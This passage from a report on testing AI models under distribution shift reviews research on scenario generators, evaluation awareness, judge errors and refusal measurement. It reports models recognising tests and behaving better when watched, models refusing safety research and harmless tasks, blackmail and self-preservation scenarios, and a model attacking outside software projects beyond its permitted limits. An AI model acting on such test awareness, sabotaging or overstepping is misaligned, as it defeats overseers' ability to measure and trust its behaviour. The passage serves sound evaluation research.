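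With small training sets, agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels. For routine use, the researchers recommend training on 500 levels, roughly the number at which agents begin to generalize. They note that the gap was small in some games only because the agents played badly on both the training levels and the new ones.

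In a second experiment, the levels always came in the same order, as they do in many commercial games. Agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen shows that even the lowest degree of novelty can be a hard test for a model with little variety in its training, but that a model can pass by training on enough output from the same generator. For this reason, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to relying on such tests. Researchers who can control only the seed can vary only the number of training levels. When an agent has trained on all but a few held-out seeds, success on those few shows little except that the agent did not memorize levels.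 Kirk and colleagues still prefer this to the older practice of testing agents on their training levels.

They recommend generators that also let the researcher set meaningful factors directly. The researcher can then train with friction between 0.5 and 1 and test at 0.2, which a seed alone does not allow. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify the parts of a game that matter and let the program fill in the rest.

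Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by expected difficulty. Values between those seen in training are probably easiest, followed by new combinations of familiar settings, and then by values beyond the trained range of an ordered factor such as friction. New values of a factor with no natural order, such as an unfamiliar game mode, are hardest. An agent trained from scratch by standard methods has no basis for handling these correctly, so it would need another source of knowledge. Language models have pretraining, but that also makes it harder for an evaluator to know which changes are new to them.

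### Generators as training material

Many generators now exist mainly to train models. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 generated environments with automatic answer checking, and *TRON* (2026) provides 520 for reasoning about images. An evaluator who writes a puzzle generator may therefore recreate one that the model's developer has already used for training.

Two studies suggest how far such training extends. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 generators for mathematics problems at about the level of the AIME, an American school competition. They trained models from the Qwen family on some problems and tested them on others that differed in one of three ways:

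- **Harder versions.** After training on rectangles inside an octagon, the model counts rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure. Training helped noticeably.
- **Combined skills.** After training separately on common factors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training helped only a little.
- **New strategies.** The method that worked in training, such as listing every case, becomes impractical, and the model has to approach the problem differently. Training helped hardly at all.

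Harder versions correspond to a parameter outside the earlier range. A problem that needs a new strategy is close to a new rule, even if its wording looks familiar. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that developers could fix many of these failures with targeted data, but warn that this might hide the underlying weakness. Newer models will score higher on all three kinds of problem, but that alone would not show whether the difference between the kinds has disappeared.

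The other study, *REASONING GYM* by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), had more encouraging results. They released more than 100 generators and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%, though it had trained on neither subject in that experiment. However, training on algebra lowered its score on ARC-style grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

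Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer, which the training also rewarded. The geometry baseline of 0.8% is low enough to raise this possibility. Gains on a held-out task within the same category were also smaller, between 2.0 and 11.7 points. Still, a model trained on generators may have learned more than those generators.

*Reasoning Core* (2026) likewise reports that four collections of generators all improved reasoning in at least some settings, though none was consistently best. To choose between training mixtures, it compares them on language tasks that none of its own generators reproduce, which is a useful precaution. Even so, compared with the full Reasoning Gym collection, a 50-task selection chosen by its results on those tasks improved scores on one benchmark and lowered them on most others.

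### Rewritten arithmetic problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known early example of a program-based test for language models. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the public arithmetic set described earlier, into templates. Each template lists the names and numbers that may change and the conditions they must satisfy, such as the answer being a whole number. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem. Further templates added one or two clauses to the problem, or a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

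These versions happen to cover all three degrees of novelty:

| Version | Closest degree | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 problems | None | 88.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | New seed | 82.1% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| One clause added | Parameter | 64.8% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Two clauses added | Parameter | 44.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Irrelevant statement added | New rule | 22.4% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

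The irrelevant statement caused by far the largest drop for all three models. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. The rows with added clauses are harder to interpret, because a longer problem usually takes more steps to solve and would be harder even for a model that had trained on it.

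Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from their generator, each with one added clause, using 50 templates that they kept out of the test. The model became slightly better at other problems with one added clause but worse at problems with two. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that a model can improve on new problems of the kind it was trained on while getting worse at problems just outside that range.

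They concluded from all their results that language models of the time could not reason logically. Later work has weakened the evidence that came from changing names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that test on 20 of the original 25 models, using a statistical model that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models.

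They also found that the program had drawn larger numbers than those in the original problems. When they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Phi-2's drop remained when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but disappeared when the model could write code to do the calculation. The drop apparently came from errors in arithmetic with larger numbers, which has little to do with whether the model had seen the problem before.

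A real drop can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues also reject the premise of such criticism. They argued in reply to an earlier critique that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve every renamed version of it, so variation in results across versions is itself a sign of weak reasoning.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies several families of change to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the problems included distracting material. The models that held up may reason better than earlier ones, but researchers had been publishing tests with irrelevant sentences since 2023, so this kind of change was no longer new by 2026.

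### Scenarios from a language model

A template works when a program can compute the right answer. For behaviour such as flattery or sabotage, someone has to write a believable situation and react to what the model does in it, and a language model can do both. Bloom, an open-source tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bloom*, does this in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** An agent reads a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, then writes a detailed account of what the test should measure.
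2. **Ideation.** The agent writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each specifies the situation, the simulated user, the instructions to the model under test, and any tools.
3. **Rollout.** An agent plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. It continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarizes the whole set.

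The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and long-running sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. They designed and generated these tests in a few days.

The evaluator keeps a configuration file fixed between runs. It contains the behaviour description, the examples, the choice of models and settings such as the maximum number of turns. The scenarios can still differ from run to run, and the conversations depend on how the tested model responds, but the elicitation rate generally varied little between repeated sets. For single-turn tests, Bloom can send every model the same prompts.

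To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of different judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next with 0.75. Both may have had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at mistakes these two models made.

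For the other check, the researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example to flatter the user or to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Bloom found a clear difference between the altered and ordinary versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The test favoured Bloom because they used the same description to instruct the altered model and to specify what Bloom should look for. A model that misbehaves only under rare conditions would be much harder to detect.

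Neither check shows that Bloom's scenarios are new to the model under test. Running the same configuration again is most like using a new random seed, and allowing more turns changes a parameter. To get a new rule, the evaluator usually has to describe a different kind of situation in the configuration.

The examples in the configuration also matter here. For the self-preservation test, Gupta and colleagues supplied a transcript from the published blackmail scenario, so the new scenarios may well resemble one developers already knew. In another test, of favouritism towards the model's own work, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios in a different format when it had no examples. An evaluator who wants a withheld family should therefore leave out examples from published tests, even though adding one example raised the elicitation rate.

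### Petri and the source of new ideas

Petri, the auditing agent that Lynch and colleagues used for their workplace scenarios, improvises more of the test. An evaluator gives it a *seed instruction* (unrelated to a random seed), which is a short plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then sets up the situation and steers the conversation in response to what the tested model does. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply, neither of which Bloom does.

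Petri is therefore suited to discovering failures and Bloom to counting them, and Gupta and colleagues suggest using them in that order. Petri's results are closer to those of a deliberate search, so its failure rates should be read with the same caution as those of Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also notes that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seed instructions.

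That version added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and included changes to make the scenarios more realistic. The new instructions cover situations such as several AI agents colluding, or a model receiving private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Anthropic ran every instruction with two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three judge models score each transcript.

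The new ideas in Petri come mostly from its users. Anthropic advises them to brainstorm widely, including about behaviours that only future models might show, and to draw on real incidents and other research. It then advises them to write rough instructions, drop those that are redundant or unclear, and try the rest on a few models. Older models can help here because they misbehave more readily. But an evaluator who keeps only the instructions that work on older models may discard a situation in which a newer model would fail.

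The library is public, so its situations count as published families under the rule given earlier. An auditor can use each instruction to generate any number of new conversations, and a developer can generate training data the same way.

A generator could go further and produce new rules of change itself. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for behaviour. It compares a model's outputs before and after an intervention, describes the differences in words, and checks whether the descriptions hold up on other material. The evaluator does not have to decide in advance what to measure, but would still need new conditions in which to measure it.

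A language model could write a list of candidate rules for the toy generator above. Showing that a proposed rule differs from everything in training would be harder, and the evaluator would need the overlap and distance checks described earlier. Until someone has tested such a system this way, it is safest to treat the model's proposals as suggestions for a person to examine.

### Choosing how to run a generator

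An evaluator can publish the generator or keep it secret. Publishing it lets outsiders find errors, and fresh seeds still prevent memorization. The evaluator can also prevent favouritism by setting the seed from a public lottery draw after the developer has fixed the model. But a developer can train on anything a public generator produces, so a good score on its shifts supports only the weakest of the three claims. Any new rule has to stay secret during testing, just as the definition of a withheld family does.

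Using a hosted language model to generate shifts makes it harder to keep the withheld family secret, because the evaluator sends the family's description to the model's provider, which may also be the developer under test. The evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, though that model may write worse scenarios.

Fixed seeds give every model the same items and let others repeat the test, but the items can leak. Fresh seeds for every model prevent that, but one model may then get an easier set. A reasonable compromise is to draw one new batch for each round of testing, run all the models on it, and publish it afterwards. Giving every model the same test is harder with Bloom and Petri because their conversations adapt to each model. The evaluator can still fix the scenarios and opening messages, and should save the complete configuration and transcripts.

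Comparable difficulty needs the most care, as the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* show. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges slightly because many values broke a template's conditions, and believed that the effect on arithmetic was negligible. Długosz and colleagues measured the numerical load of a problem by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in it:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

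A problem with the numbers 8, 12 and 40 has a load of about 3.6. If the program replaces them with 35, 120 and 400, the load rises to about 6.2, although the solution steps are the same. An evaluator could reject new versions whose load differs much from the original's. The same approach works for other features that affect difficulty, such as the length of a document or the number of tools a task requires.

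Stojanovski and colleagues separate three types of parameter in their generators. Difficulty parameters control things like the size of a graph, structural parameters change the nature of the problem, and stylistic parameters change only its presentation. To test new wording fairly, an evaluator can vary the stylistic parameters and leave the others alone. Otherwise, changes in difficulty can hide the effects of everything else. When the researchers moved from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 71.9 points on code and 33.8 points on graph problems.

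Some generated items will also be broken. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Having people review a sample is even more important when a language model writes the items, because no program can check whether a scenario makes sense.

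### When one model writes both the training data and the test

Developers increasingly use language models to write training scenarios. Claude generated the training scenarios for Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments, described earlier. Claude models also wrote Bloom's test scenarios and acted as one of Petri's two auditors. If the same kind of model writes both the training and test scenarios, the two sets may share patterns, such as stock company names, a familiar order of events, or a typical way of introducing temptation. The tested model could learn to behave well when it recognizes those patterns, and its score on supposedly new scenarios would then make it look more robust than it is.

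This is an inference, since none of the studies of Bloom or Petri measures whether a shared author makes a model look safer. Evidence does support the first step, that models differ in how they write tests. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

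The choice of model for the rollout stage also affected the results. In tests for the quirk of growing enthusiasm, the scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10 with most of the models that played the user, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. If results depend this much on which model writes or runs the test, they could also depend on whether the tested model was trained on that model's output.

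An evaluator could measure the effect by crossing authors and models. Suppose model X trained on scenarios by author P, and model Y on scenarios by author Q. The evaluator has P and Q each write a new test and gives both tests to both models. These failure rates are invented:

| | Test by P | Test by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (trained on P's scenarios) | 4% | 12% |
| Model Y (trained on Q's scenarios) | 11% | 5% |

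The average advantage of facing a familiar author is

$$\frac{(12-4)+(11-5)}{2} = 7 \text{ points}.$$

If Q's test is harder, both models will do worse on it, and the difference will cancel out of the formula. A difference in overall safety between the models will also cancel out. The calculation assumes that these effects are additive, which is less plausible when failure rates are close to zero. It also requires developers to disclose which models wrote their training data.

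Without that information, an evaluator can still use generators from several developers and report the results separately. If a model does well on one generator's shifts and badly on the rest, the evaluator should investigate why. Using several generators helps less than it seems to if they were trained on similar web text or on each other's output, so it also helps to have people write at least one family from their own experience, without seeing any generated examples. To check whether the human-written scenarios are simply harder than the generated ones, the evaluator can run older reference models on both sets, as in the procedure for finished models.

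Anyone with access to the training data can also check for overlap directly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. On two random halves of the training data, the classifier's AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A similar AUC on a supposedly new test would be a warning that its prompts resemble the training prompts. A high AUC is less informative, because the classifier may have picked up a trivial difference such as length.

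*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses a judge model instead. The judge reads a description of what is supposed to be new about a test set and counts how many training examples fit it. The description of "scheming" fitted every item in the test set and at most 0.4% of the examples in two training sets. The description of "controlling" behaviour fitted 7.8% of one training set. That may be enough to make the family familiar, since the image classifiers needed only a few examples of a corruption to learn it. The judge will miss any shared habit that the description leaves out, so this check works better for finding a known rule in the training data than for detecting a common author.

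## Checking that the test measures the shift

The failure rate on a withheld family can mislead even if the evaluator chose the family well and kept it secret. The model may have recognized the test and behaved better than it would in use. The shift may have made some items impossible or changed their answers. The judge may mislabel responses because of the shift, or the model may have passed by refusing everything. Any of these faults can make a fragile model look robust, and some can also make a robust model look fragile.

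### When the model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Tests on held-out families probably trigger it more often than ordinary tests do, because unfamiliarity can itself be a hint that a situation is staged.

In an early case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of test conversations, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic's researchers found internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". These features had grown stronger during training and were active on the emails in a blackmail test. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

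Training on scenarios that resemble tests may well make the problem worse. Besides the habits of individual scenario writers discussed in the previous section, a model can learn to recognize features that many staged dilemmas share, such as a damaging secret that appears in the inbox just when it would be useful. If the model behaves well only when it sees these features, it may pass even a test whose mechanism is new to it and still fail in ordinary use.

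*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues which suggests that a model can score as safer because training taught it how evaluations work, even if its reasoning never refers to one. When a model does reason about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the test to a contaminated one, which the model saw in training.

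Awareness of being tested can also produce a false failure, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. The result still matters, because other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits in real incidents.

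### Measuring awareness

The easiest check is to have a language model search the reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives only a lower bound. Donnelly and colleagues report UK AISI's figures for two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was less aware of being tested, judging by the first row. The second row suggests it was more aware, although a model that identifies a test when asked may not have thought about it earlier.

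Reading a model's activations doesn't yet reliably show whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal direction in six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but its rank correlation with what the models said about being tested never exceeded 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

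Different measures can rank the same models differently on awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while the Petri results suggested the opposite.

An evaluator can at least compare runs with and without stated awareness. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 40% of runs and fails 1% of those, but fails 10% of the rest. The overall failure rate is

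$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.4\%,$$

and 10% is the more cautious estimate of failures in use. Even that may be too low if the model silently recognized the test in some of the other runs.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers. Suspicion also did not always prevent unsafe actions. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

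OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations overall and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed awareness, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. Unstated awareness still might, particularly as OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what its written reasoning revealed.

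In tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's card for the next release, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

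### Making a test harder to recognize

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from poor staging, such as a tool that returns implausible output, and evaluators can usually fix the staging. *Task-driven* awareness comes from the task itself. For example, a request to weaken the oversight of an AI system may look like a test however well the evaluator stages it.

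To separate the simulator's effect from that of the tasks, they summarized the tasks in real coding sessions from their own institute and ran those ordinary tasks through their simulator. When shown a real and a simulated session side by side, the best of the tested models identified the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulator was fairly convincing. The models still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real sessions, presumably mostly because of the tasks.

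In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the environment-driven cues while leaving the tasks intact. It made two changes:

- **A realism classifier.** A language model checks each message or tool result that the auditor writes. If it looks implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the tested model sees it.
- **Edited seed instructions.** Researchers added specific names, places and background, removed wording that hinted at a lack of oversight, and made the opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous.

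On Claude models, the median relative drop in awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the edited instructions alone and 47.3% with both. A 47.3% drop would, for example, take a model from 40% awareness to about 21%, so much of it would remain. Anthropic developed the changes by looking at stated awareness and has no concrete evidence of how much they reduce awareness that models don't state.

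OpenAI's *deployment simulation* starts from real conversations instead. As described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a developer takes a conversation between a user and an earlier model, keeps everything up to one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. On three measures of awareness, the rates for simulated traffic were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real traffic.

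Real traffic will contain few examples of a new family, so this method can't replace a withheld-family test. But an evaluator could insert the new shift into real conversations instead of inventing the whole setting. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats. Williams and colleagues used it to make predictions that were less accurate but still informative. The evaluator should check that the insertion hasn't created a new clue, by testing whether a model can tell altered conversations from untouched ones.

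### Items that the shift has broken

Petri's more realistic scenarios also reduced unprompted initiative in some models. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had sometimes missed or ignored the less conspicuous opportunities to misbehave. A model that passes because it didn't notice an opportunity hasn't shown that it would resist one.

The same can happen in the office-assistant test from the previous section, where the generator can plant an instruction deep inside a long document. Suppose the assistant obeys the instruction in 20 of 200 documents, a failure rate of 10%, but the software had cut off 80 of the documents before the planted instruction. The assistant received the instruction in only 120 documents, so the real failure rate is about 17%. A reviewer who looked only at the failures would miss this, because the cut-off documents were all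 counted as passes, so the review has to include passes too.

A shift can also change the right answer. In British English, "half ten" means 10:30, but the German "halb zehn" means 9:30. If a translator renders "half ten" as "halb zehn" in an arithmetic problem and keeps the old answer key, a model that solves the German version correctly will get no credit. A sign of this fault is that good models fail the same item, especially if they all give the same "wrong" answer.

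Three precautions catch most broken items:

- **A human baseline.** People should attempt both the original and shifted items. If their accuracy falls from 96% to 93% while the model's falls from 95% to 70%, the shift has not simply made the task much harder for everyone. People may need a dictionary or a decoding program if the question is whether the information is still there.
- **A label check.** Two people should work out the answer to each shifted item without seeing the original key. For a safety test, they should decide whether the request is still harmful, because a bad translation can turn a dangerous request into nonsense.
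- **A discarding rule.** The evaluator should write it down before seeing any model's results. A simple version drops an item if the two people disagree with each other or with the key, and drops it for every model.

Without a fixed rule for removing items, an evaluator may be tempted to look closely only at the items a favoured model fails. The evaluator should report how many items the rule removed from each family. If it removed a third of the withheld family and almost none of the published one, the remaining withheld items may be unusually easy, and repairing the shift is better than comparing the scores.

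### Judges that fail on one family

Most large safety tests use a language model to label responses, and an unusual response can mislead this judge as easily as an unusual prompt can mislead the model being tested. The judge may label a harmful encoded answer safe because it looks like gibberish, or label a harmless story unsafe because it contains alarming words.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. JADES did best on the first set, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses. JADES divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed on 89.5%. Judges that relied on a single overall verdict generally did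 worse.

The second set had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with the 78% a judge would get by labelling every attack a failure. The published rates imply that it flagged about 85 responses, of which about 30 were false alarms, and missed about 18 real successes. Its estimate of the attack success rate, 26%, was close to the true 22% only because the misses offset many of the false alarms, which might not happen on another family.

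These results don't identify a judge that an evaluator can trust without checking it. Mu ran most of the judges on one shared language model, so they may perform differently in their original form. All the data were in English. JADES came from the same research as the first set of responses, though it was also the best judge on the second set. Mu warns that overall agreement can hide systematic errors on some items, and in a withheld-family test those items may be the ones that matter.

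The evaluator therefore needs human labels from each family. Draw a random sample of the responses the judge failed and another of those it passed. Hide the judge's verdict and the model's name from the people who label them. If the judge fails a share $p$ of the responses, people confirm a share $a$ of those failures, and people find that a share $b$ of the passes should have been failures, the corrected failure rate is

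$$r = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

In this invented example, the judge creates a gap between two families that does not exist:

| | Published family | Withheld family |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate according to the judge ($p$) | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Judge's failures that people confirm ($a$) | 84% | 40% |
| Judge's passes that people overturn ($b$) | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Corrected failure rate ($r$) | 10% | 10% |

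The model is twice as likely to fail on the withheld family according to the judge's labels, but the whole difference comes from false alarms. The correction needs a fair number of human labels, because with only 100 passes checked in the withheld family, each additional error people find would raise the corrected rate by nearly 0.8 percentage points.

When failures are rare, people should read every failure the judge reports, if there are few enough. In the UK AISI study, an automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage of safety research. Souly and colleagues reviewed a subset by hand, and every flag they checked was a false alarm.

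A second judge from a different model family is an easier but weaker check than human labels. *SayDo* used one to check its classifier of evaluation awareness and found high agreement (Cohen's κ of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human labels on a new family of shifts.

### Models that refuse everything

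Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses to do, so these refusals weaken the evidence that the two models wouldn't sabotage such research.

To detect a model that refuses every shifted request, the evaluator can pair each harmful item with a harmless one that has the same shift and a similar length. For example, an encoded request to break into a stranger's email account could be paired with a request, in the same encoding, for help recovering one's own. Unshifted harmless requests would not reveal this problem, because a model may answer those normally and still refuse anything encoded. The pairs also show when a model cannot read the encoding, because it will give useless answers to both requests.

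In this invented example, a developer retrains a model and tests both versions on such pairs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model complies with (failures) | 20% | 2% |
| Harmless requests the model refuses | 3% | 35% |
| Average share handled correctly | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Pairs with both requests handled correctly | 77% to 80% | 63% to 65% |

The first row, taken alone, shows a tenfold improvement. The last row is a range because we can't tell from the individual rates whether the errors fall in the same pairs, but the model has become worse even at the favourable end of that range.

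The new version does not refuse blindly. If it had simply refused a random 90% of the requests it used to answer, failures would also have fallen to 2%, but refusals of harmless requests would have risen to about 90%. To see whether it has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, the evaluator can use a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful items}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless items}),$$

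where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Before retraining, $d' = 0.84 - (-1.88) = 2.72$. Afterwards it is $2.05 - (-0.39) = 2.44$. Under the measure's usual assumptions, the model has become more cautious and slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common and serious the harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests the new version prevents 18 failures and refuses about 32,000 more harmless requests. That might be acceptable if each failure could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if each produces a rude poem. The evaluator should report both error rates and, preferably, set a limit on wrongful refusals before the test.

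The harmless items also need checking. Souly and colleagues included ordinary research tasks as controls, such as improving a model's mathematics, but the models sometimes refused these too. This was partly because the auditor had been told to look for misalignment and rewrote some tasks to make them more troubling. For example, it changed the mathematics task to teaching models to do pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn. The researchers removed that instruction for a further set of controls.

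### The order of checks

These checks apply to every family, published and withheld, and come before any comparison of scores. Later checks rely on earlier ones, because people can't assess a response to a broken item, and a faulty judge will also miscount refusals.

1. **Items.** Have people answer the shifted items, and apply the discarding rule.
2. **Exposure.** Confirm from the transcripts, including those of passes, that the model received the shifted material and had a real opportunity to fail.
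3. **Judge.** Have people label a blind sample of passes and failures from each family, then correct the failure rates or replace the judge.
4. **Harmless partners.** Compare wrongful refusals with the limit set in advance.
5. **Awareness.** Count stated suspicion, ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, and compare both rates with those for real conversations. Where suspicion is common, improve the staging and rerun the test, or report the good behaviour as behaviour under suspected testing.

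## Comparing models and stating how sure the result is

After these checks, the evaluator has a corrected failure rate for each model on each family. It is easy to conclude too much from these rates, as the invented example below shows for two models and six withheld families (W1 to W6) of 500 items each.

| | Published tests | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | W5 | W6 | Withheld mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
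| Model A | 2% | 4% | 6% | 30% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| Model B | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| A minus B (points) | −6 | −5 | −4 | 18 | −5 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

Model A looks safer than Model B on the published tests but less safe on the withheld families. Whether that reversal would hold on other unseen families depends on how much the bottom row varies.

### Six families are a sample of six

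For a claim about unseen families, the sample size is six, the number of families in the table, even though each model answered 3,000 items. Testing another thousand items from W3 would make the estimated failure rate on W3 more precise, but we would learn almost nothing about a seventh family.

An evaluator who treated those 3,000 items as independent would get a 95% interval of 1.4 to 4.6 points for the difference, and would wrongly announce that B is safer on unseen families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, warns against this error, known as pseudoreplication. It also gives a standard formula for the damage. With $m$ items per family and a correlation $c$ between items in the same family, the variance of the mean is larger than under independence by the factor

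$$1 + c\,(m-1).$$

For Model A, $c$ is only about 0.115, but with 500 items per family the factor is about 58, so the 3,000 items give about as much information on A's average failure rate as 51 independent items would.

The same point applies to the difference between the models. If $G$ is the number of families and $n$ the number of items in each, the variance of the mean difference $\bar d$ has two parts:

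$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\tau^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gn}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance across families of the true difference between the two models, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between items within a family. The six differences in the table have a variance of 106.4 squared points. If the two models' errors on individual items are unrelated, about 3.8 of that comes from the choice of items, and the other 102.6 is variation between families. Adding more items to each family would reduce only the part that comes from the choice of items.

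*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in leaderboards for AI agents. The paper estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The projected reliability for ranking models across varied tasks was about 0.44 when a fixed number of tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number were spread over nine.

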